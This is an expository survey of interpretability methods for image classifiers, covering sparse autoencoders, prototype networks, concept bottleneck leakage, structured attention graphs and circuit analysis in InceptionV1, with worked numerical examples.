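d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point to the corners of a triangle. The first unit then responds to all three features, so studying it alone would be confusing. But if the activity is (−0.5, 0.87), the simplest description is that the second feature is active and the others are not.

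An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input in another form and then reconstructs it. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the basic version. For activity a, the code z and the reconstruction â are

z = max(0, W_enc a + b_enc),
â = W_dec z + b_dec,

and training minimises

L = mean squared error between â and a + λ × mean of |z|.

The columns of W_dec form the dictionary of feature directions. The first term of L rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. In the triangle example, the codes (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) give the same reconstruction because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is smaller for the first code, whose entries add up to 1 instead of 2.5.

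The penalty also distorts the code. For a single feature of true strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so every feature comes out too weak and the weakest disappear. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) builds on a common alternative, the Top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k strongest entries and sets the rest to zero.

### Aircraft features

Sharma applied the method to a ConvNeXt network that classifies aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last convolutional stage produces a 7 × 7 grid with 768 channels, so each photograph supplied 49 lists of 768 numbers. Sharma trained one autoencoder with 8,192 features on all of these lists. Because every grid cell shares the same dictionary of features, a feature such as "landing gear" needs only one entry, wherever it appears in the photograph.

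The reconstructions captured 99.8% of the variation in the network's activity. Sharma examined the image patches that most activated the strongest features and chose eight that seemed to have a recognisable theme, such as cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded only to its theme. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engines, and all of its 50 strongest patches came from Boeing 737s.

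Sharma then tested whether the features mattered to the classifier, using the photographs that excited each one most.

| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's score | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's grid cell and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur an equally large random area | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature from one grid cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature from all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0% |

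The features clearly helped locate important parts of the photographs, but no single feature was decisive. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and places. Blurring an area disturbs all the features there, while removing one feature leaves the others intact.

Some of the gap arises because global average pooling immediately follows this layer, so a change in one cell has only 1/49 of its full effect on the average. The control for removing features was also weak. Removing a random feature had almost no effect, but most features in a sparse code are inactive, so there was probably nothing to remove. Removing groups of related features, as Sharma proposes, would better test how much the classifier relies on landing gear or windows.

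### Measuring whether the features make sense

Sharma judged the features by eye, which is impractical for thousands of them. Researchers often use substitutes, such as reconstruction error or the number of active features. The Monosemanticity Score measures the similarity among the images that most activate a feature.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) compares several of these measures with a score adapted from research on language models. For each feature, a language model receives captions of image patches and the feature's activity on each patch, then proposes a description of the feature. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on new patches, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A survey of people supported the new score. The established measures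 did not correlate with the new score or with each other.

These results are a reason for caution about claims, based on a single number, that one autoencoder is more interpretable than another. The new score also has limits, because it can detect a feature only if the captions mention it. A feature for a particular curve or shade might score low merely because the caption left it out.

Comparing features with human labels is a more direct check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that artificial scenes provide known features to compare against but are visually simpler than photographs. Annotated photographs are more realistic, but a feature that matches none of the labels may still be real.

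### Autoencoders that respect symmetry

Sharing one dictionary between grid cells takes care of shifts, at least those by whole cells, but not rotations. If a network's activity changes when an image turns, an ordinary autoencoder may need a separate entry for the same feature in each orientation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, express the problem as follows. Let a(x) be the network's activity on image x, with

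a(x) = Σₖ zₖ dₖ.

If rotating the image by a quarter turn multiplies the activity by some matrix M, then

a(rotated x) = Σₖ zₖ (M dₖ).

The amounts zₖ stay the same and only the directions change. An autoencoder that does not account for this has to learn dₖ, Mdₖ, M²dₖ and M³dₖ as four unrelated features.

Erdogan and Lucic learn the two parts separately. In one version of their method, the autoencoder receives the activity for a rotated image but has to reconstruct the activity for the upright one, which encourages it to give both the same code. A separate calculation finds the matrix M that best predicts how rotation changes the activity. For images of simple shapes, M accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the rotated activity in all three networks tested, and for galaxies and blood cells, 88–95%.

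They then trained simple classifiers to predict known properties of the images, such as the type of galaxy or blood cell, from the autoencoders' output. Classifiers using the new autoencoders were more accurate than those using ordinary ones, even ordinary ones with four times as many features. This was true for the galaxies and blood cells even though the new autoencoders generally reconstructed the activity less well there. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to how useful the features are, which fits Chiaburu and colleagues' results.

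The experiments don't show that people find the new features easier to understand, or that the original network uses them. The method also removes differences that may be real, as does averaging a sensitivity map over transformations. If a network recognises upright faces better than inverted ones, a shared code for "face" hides that difference, and only M retains some trace of it.

### Naming a feature

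A classifier's internal features can distinguish explanations that a sensitivity map cannot. If the map for a wolf photograph highlights the snowy ground, someone who finds the channel responsible can look at other photographs that activate it. White walls would suggest that the channel responds to whiteness, and sand dunes would suggest texture. The same channel applies to every wolf photograph, so there is no need to average maps in which the snow lies in different places.

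Naming a feature adds a risk, because the name can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In the wolf example, channel 1 contributes 5.4 whether it detects snow or something else, but the claim that "the classifier relies on snow" also assumes that the channel detects snow. The supposed dog-head unit responded to fur, and the network that seemed sensitive to red probably used only stripes and triangles. A name can also be too broad. If a feature called "landing gear" responds only to Boeing 737s, its name is a poor basis for predicting how the classifier treats an Airbus.

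Anyone can check a sensitivity map by covering the highlighted region. Naming a channel is a larger claim, and the name needs to be tested on images that did not suggest it. For the snow channel, the experimenter could recolour the snow brown while keeping its texture, or replace it with a smooth white floor, and record both the channel's activity and the wolf score. If the activity falls but the score doesn't, the name may be right, but other features can make up for the channel's lower activity. The test should also include images that activate the channel only moderately, because the 50 that activate it most can look alike even if its weaker responses have a different cause.

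For a single decision, it is often enough to know that the evidence lies in the background, which an occlusion map can show without identifying the feature there. But to predict how the classifier will treat wolves photographed in summer, someone has to decide what that feature is, and may get it wrong.

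## Explaining a decision by parts, prototypes and circuits

A list of named features doesn't show how the classifier combines them. A high wolf score, for example, might require both pointed ears and snow, or either might be enough. Some researchers have built classifiers whose last step people can follow, such as a sum over small patches, a comparison with stored examples or a decision based on named concepts. Others keep the existing network and search for combinations of image regions that are enough for it to assign a class, or use its weights to trace how one feature feeds into the next.

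### Adding up small patches

BagNets are convolutional networks that judge each small patch of a photograph separately and average the results. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them from ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. Each position in the last layer then depends on a patch of only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, depending on the version. A linear layer converts the features of each patch xᵤ into evidence e(xᵤ) for a class, and the class score is

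f(x) = (1/n) Σᵤ e(xᵤ),

where n is the number of patches. The patch values form a map that accounts for the whole score. Class activation mapping also divides an ordinary network's score exactly among positions, but each position there can draw on most of the image. In a BagNet, the evidence must come from the patch itself.

With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Because the patches are so small, a person can inspect all the pixels that contributed to each piece of evidence. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, since people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. One BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces resembled those of a green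 apple.

The main objection is that a sum doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged. Suppose each wheel adds 3 to the total evidence for "bicycle", the frame and saddle add 1 each, and everything else adds nothing. A bicycle then scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, while five loose wheels score 15. The classifier is invariant to shifts of the whole object, but also to almost any rearrangement of its parts.

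Ordinary networks may share some of this weakness. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept local patterns but destroyed overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Covering several regions more than about 30 pixels apart changed VGG-16's class score by roughly the sum of the changes from covering each region alone. Distant regions interacted more strongly in deeper networks, so a sum of patches describes those networks less well.

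BagNet maps were also good at locating what other networks rely on. When the researchers masked the 100 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels ranked highest in these maps, about 13% of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. Masking based on maps computed from ResNet-50 itself, including gradient maps and integrated gradients, left it between 0.38 and 0.55. Some of this advantage may arise because masking with a smooth map tends to cover whole parts of an object, while masking with a speckled one leaves gaps. The exact breakdown applies only to the BagNet's own decision.

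### Matching parts to prototypes

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, used it to tell apart 200 species of birds. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length, and the network compares it with the vector z at every grid position:

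similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a very small constant. The similarity is high when the vectors nearly coincide and close to zero when they are far apart. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, so a bird's head can match its prototype anywhere in the photograph. Observers who don't know where a target will appear do much the same in the usual model, although they match templates of pixels instead of features.

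Each species has ten prototypes, and a final linear layer adds up the similarities to all 2,000. During the first stage of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match with a head prototype of that species scored 3.954, and the best match with the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. With the starting weights, these two prototypes contribute

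clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23,
Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

Training also replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a photograph of the same species. A user can then see the patch that the vector came from next to the matching part of the new photograph. Because each template comes from one patch in one photograph, it avoids the averaging over many positions that flattens a classification image. Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same convolutional networks without prototypes.

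### Do the matching patches really match?

Two patches with similar feature vectors can look different to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. In one example, a head prototype that had matched the bird's head matched its stomach even more strongly after the noise was added. The network still identified the species correctly, although its explanation no longer made sense.

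Their second experiment is closer to what might happen by accident. They compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. For test images from those species, similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when they used the uncompressed version, although the two versions looked almost identical. The network had learned to use the faint artefacts left by compression, but a user shown two similar bird heads couldn't tell. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dismiss prototypes because of this, and they report that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

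Another objection is that ProtoPNet may show the match in the wrong place. To display a match, it enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this assumes features keep their positions as they pass through the network. Yet each grid position also depends on pixels outside the corresponding part of the photograph. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) changed only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. In one example the similarity fell by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different part of the image.

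Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by passing each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area hidden. They penalised any difference between the two similarity maps, which lengthened training by about 40%. Hiding random rectangles in the training images helped further.

### Processing each part alone

Sacha and colleagues looked for the most damaging change, which doesn't show how much the network normally depends on the rest of the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this dependence in vision transformers, where self-attention mixes information from all patches. They made each network process each region in its explanation without the other patches. The accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet on the 200 bird species fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Some of that drop could be due to the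 unfamiliar input, so they retrained the last layers under the same restriction, but accuracy rose only to 54.3%.

They also replaced each part with the average colour and measured how much evidence the network still assigned to it. For ProtoPNet, 83.7% of the evidence remained. Most of the evidence that the explanation had credited to a bird's wing, for example, could therefore have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

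Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides an object into up to six parts and processes each one separately. It then processes each pair of parts together and computes

class score = sum of the part terms + sum of the pair terms.

Six parts form up to 15 pairs. A pair term lets the classifier use evidence that neither part supplies alone, which a BagNet cannot do for distant patches. IsoPartFormer identified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for a version in which all the parts could exchange information. A smaller version, the same size as the largest competing network, reached 90.7%.

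The researchers then removed parts from photographs and compared the actual effects with the contributions each explanation had assigned to those parts. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for six competing methods. In a pilot study with 33 people, participants correctly predicted IsoPartFormer's decisions 51.5% of the time from its explanations, compared with 38.4% for Grad-CAM maps, but the study was too small to rank the methods reliably.

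IsoPartFormer's explanations are still incomplete in two ways. The division into parts relies on features computed from the whole photograph, so the surroundings can affect which pixels count as "wing". The network also centres each part before processing it, so a pair term seems to reflect how two parts look together but not how far apart they are.

### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have defined, such as "striped" or "has wings", and then chooses the class from that list. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions in sequence:

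ĉ = g(x), ŷ = h(ĉ),

where ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted class. A user can read the list, correct a mistake and see whether the decision changes. Prototypes leave people to guess what two patches have in common, whereas a bottleneck supplies a word for it.

The predicted concepts are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can contain more information than the concepts' names suggest. For example, a model might have to tell zebras from tigers using only the concept "striped".

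| | Zebras | Tigers |
|---|---|---|
| True value of "striped" | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted value | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Decision if values above 0.85 mean "zebra" | Zebra | Tiger |

The concept is true of both tigers and zebras, so it cannot distinguish them, and with equal numbers of each the best possible accuracy is 50%. Yet the model is always right, because the network encodes the class in the decimals of the concept's value. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this problem, called leakage, as the accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow, which is 50 percentage points here. A user's corrections can then do harm. If someone changes a tiger's 0.8 to the true value of 1, the model classifies it as a zebra.

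Checking the concepts' accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because "striped" is correct for every animal in the example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, beginning with the concepts least related to the class. The predicted concepts leak if the classifier trained on them performs better.

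The obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before choosing the class, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc way of imposing a bottleneck. Rounding would remove the leak in the example, but it would also reduce accuracy to 50%, because the list of concepts was already inadequate. For someone who needs to correct the model, that lower figure at least accurately measures how well the named concepts can predict the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also warns that restricting a classifier to its concepts can greatly reduce accuracy.

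Newer models show that leakage can be avoided. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in November 2026, tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts. If a classifier relies on their meaning, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The new model showed no sign of leakage, whereas the earlier LF-CBM leaked strongly because its last layer used continuous concept values.

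Even without leakage, a concept's name can be wrong, as with any internal feature. The network that predicts "striped" might be relying on savannah grass. The bottleneck shows how the decision follows from the concepts, but not how the network predicts those concepts from the image.

### Listing the combinations that are enough

Structured attention graphs explain an existing classifier by showing several sets of image regions, each of which is enough by itself for the classifier's decision. For example, if a classifier is 95% confident that a photograph shows a goldfinch, we can cover the head, the wing or both and see how its confidence changes.

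| Visible | Confidence in "goldfinch" |
|---|---|
| Head and wing | 0.95 |
| Head only | 0.93 |
| Wing only | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0.04 |

Covering the head lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.91, and covering the wing lowers it to 0.93, so an occlusion map gives the head 0.04 and the wing 0.02. Covering both lowers the confidence by 0.91, far more than the sum of these values, 0.06. A method that looks for one small region that keeps the confidence high could highlight only the head. A reader of that map would wrongly conclude that the classifier needs the head, when its confidence is still 0.91 without it. The accurate explanation is the rule "head or wing", which a list with one number per region cannot express.

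Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, automated the search for such rules. They divided each photograph into 7 × 7 patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations, sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original confidence, where removing any patch drops the confidence below that level. In the goldfinch example the threshold is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the head and the wing each qualify.

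There are 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, possible sets of patches, too many to test, so the researchers used beam search. It starts from several promising patches, tries adding others to each, and keeps only the best few combinations at every step. The resulting graph starts with up to three different sufficient sets. Below each set, it shows how the confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time, which reveals the set's essential patches.

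For about 80% of ImageNet photographs, VGGNet needed no more than ten patches, a fifth of the image. Grad-CAM found regions that small for only about half of the photographs. With the widest search, 79% of the photographs had only one explanation (a sufficient set of patches) if explanations could share no patches, and 59% had only one if they could share a single patch. The paper also gives averages of about two and five explanations per image, but these don't fit its breakdown, which implies an average closer to 1.2 when explanations share no patches. Beam search can miss explanations, so the true number may be higher.

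Where several explanations exist, people benefit from seeing them. Sixty students each looked at ten photographs and chose which of two partly covered versions the classifier would recognise with more confidence. They averaged 8.6 out of 10 with the graphs, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, another map method; guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account by the same research group, reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while the maps made no significant difference.

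The test suited the graphs, though, because they already show confidence values for partly covered images and the questions were about more such images. The later account also says that the study used images with multiple explanations, so the benefit may be smaller for ordinary photographs. Participants could click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. Without this feature, they scored significantly lower but still beat the map groups. The graphs also took longer to read.

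A structured attention graph has the same problems as other masking methods because its confidence values come from photographs with most of their content missing. Its patches also lie on a fixed grid, each 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so shifting the bird by 10 pixels could change the list of sufficient sets even if the classifier were perfectly invariant to shifts.

### Reading circuits from weights

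A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, the weights from one channel to a channel in the next layer form a small grid, with each weight corresponding to a position of the earlier feature relative to the later one. The earlier feature makes the later channel more active where the weight is positive and suppresses it where the weight is negative. Once researchers know what the two channels detect, they can read the grid as part of a procedure for detecting the later feature.

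*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines how curve detectors in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, are built from simpler ones. These channels respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each is tuned to a particular orientation. The weights connecting a simpler curve detector in the previous layer to one of these channels form a 5 × 5 grid. If the two detectors are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve at successive points along a longer one. If their orientations are opposite, the weights along that path are negative.

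A circuit can also show how a network becomes tolerant of a change in its input. InceptionV1 has separate channels for dog heads facing left and facing right, which suppress each other over several layers. A later channel then responds to either. An average template for this channel would blend the two directions, but the weights show that it takes input from two separate detectors.

Researchers have tested the curve detectors more thoroughly than most features. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the detector channels had responded to each. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's total response. Many of the other images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. Artificial curves drawn at the right angle produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the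 channels' average.

The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the original worked. The handmade detectors responded to curves of different sizes and orientations much as the originals did. If the researchers had misunderstood the main mechanism, the responses would probably have differed more, whereas a visualisation can look convincing even if nobody knows how the channel works.

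### How rotated copies shorten an explanation

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in the same layer that are roughly rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the weights rotate along with the features. If T turns every feature by the same angle, then

weights from a to b ≈ weights from T(a) to T(b),

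apart from the rotation of the grid itself. What matters is the angle between the two detectors, not the orientation of either.

If two layers each have four detectors, each rotated 90 degrees from the next, there are 4 × 4 = 16 grids of weights to explain. Because of the symmetry, only four need explaining, one for each possible angle between an earlier and a later detector. With ten orientations in each layer, 100 grids would reduce to ten. The same network also contains families of features that differ in size or colour, and pairs that are mirror images.

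Convolution already provides the largest simplification of this kind, because researchers need to understand each shared filter only once. Olah and colleagues contrast this with biological vision, where a feature may have tens of thousands of copies at different positions. Weight sharing therefore makes a circuit much shorter to describe, although it also helps to flatten a classification image.

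Unlike the shared filters, the rotated copies arise through training, and their symmetry is only approximate. The ten curve detectors don't cover every orientation, though other channels that respond to two orientations partly fill the gaps. One copy may also have a connection that the others lack, so an explanation of the whole family can miss it. Researchers can instead build rotation into a network, as they do with shifts. When Olah and colleagues did so, the network learned similar families of curve and fur detectors. Its accuracy was very poor, but they had not tried to tune it.

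### From circuits to whole networks

The work on curves also shows how much effort a complete explanation would take. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 channels in all, according to Distill, which published the research. The basic function of a family of channels is often clear at a glance, so a rough catalogue would take far less time than a thousand studies of this depth, but it would leave many of the weights unexplained.

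Channels that respond to several unrelated things are a more fundamental obstacle. InceptionV1 has a dedicated car detector in one layer, built from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. If a channel with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single grid of weights must represent 25 possible relationships.

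Sparse autoencoders have removed part of this obstacle. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the original family. The gaps were therefore partly a result of looking only at individual channels. The autoencoders also separated some mixed channels into features with clearer meanings.

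This progress has been in the early layers, where features are simple and symmetry is common. Tracing a decision to the class score is harder, because a network can spread its evidence over many weak features, as Sharma's aircraft classifier seemed to do. A circuit for one aircraft label would have to include all these features and how they combine, and it might be too large for a person to follow even if every weight had a clear meaning.
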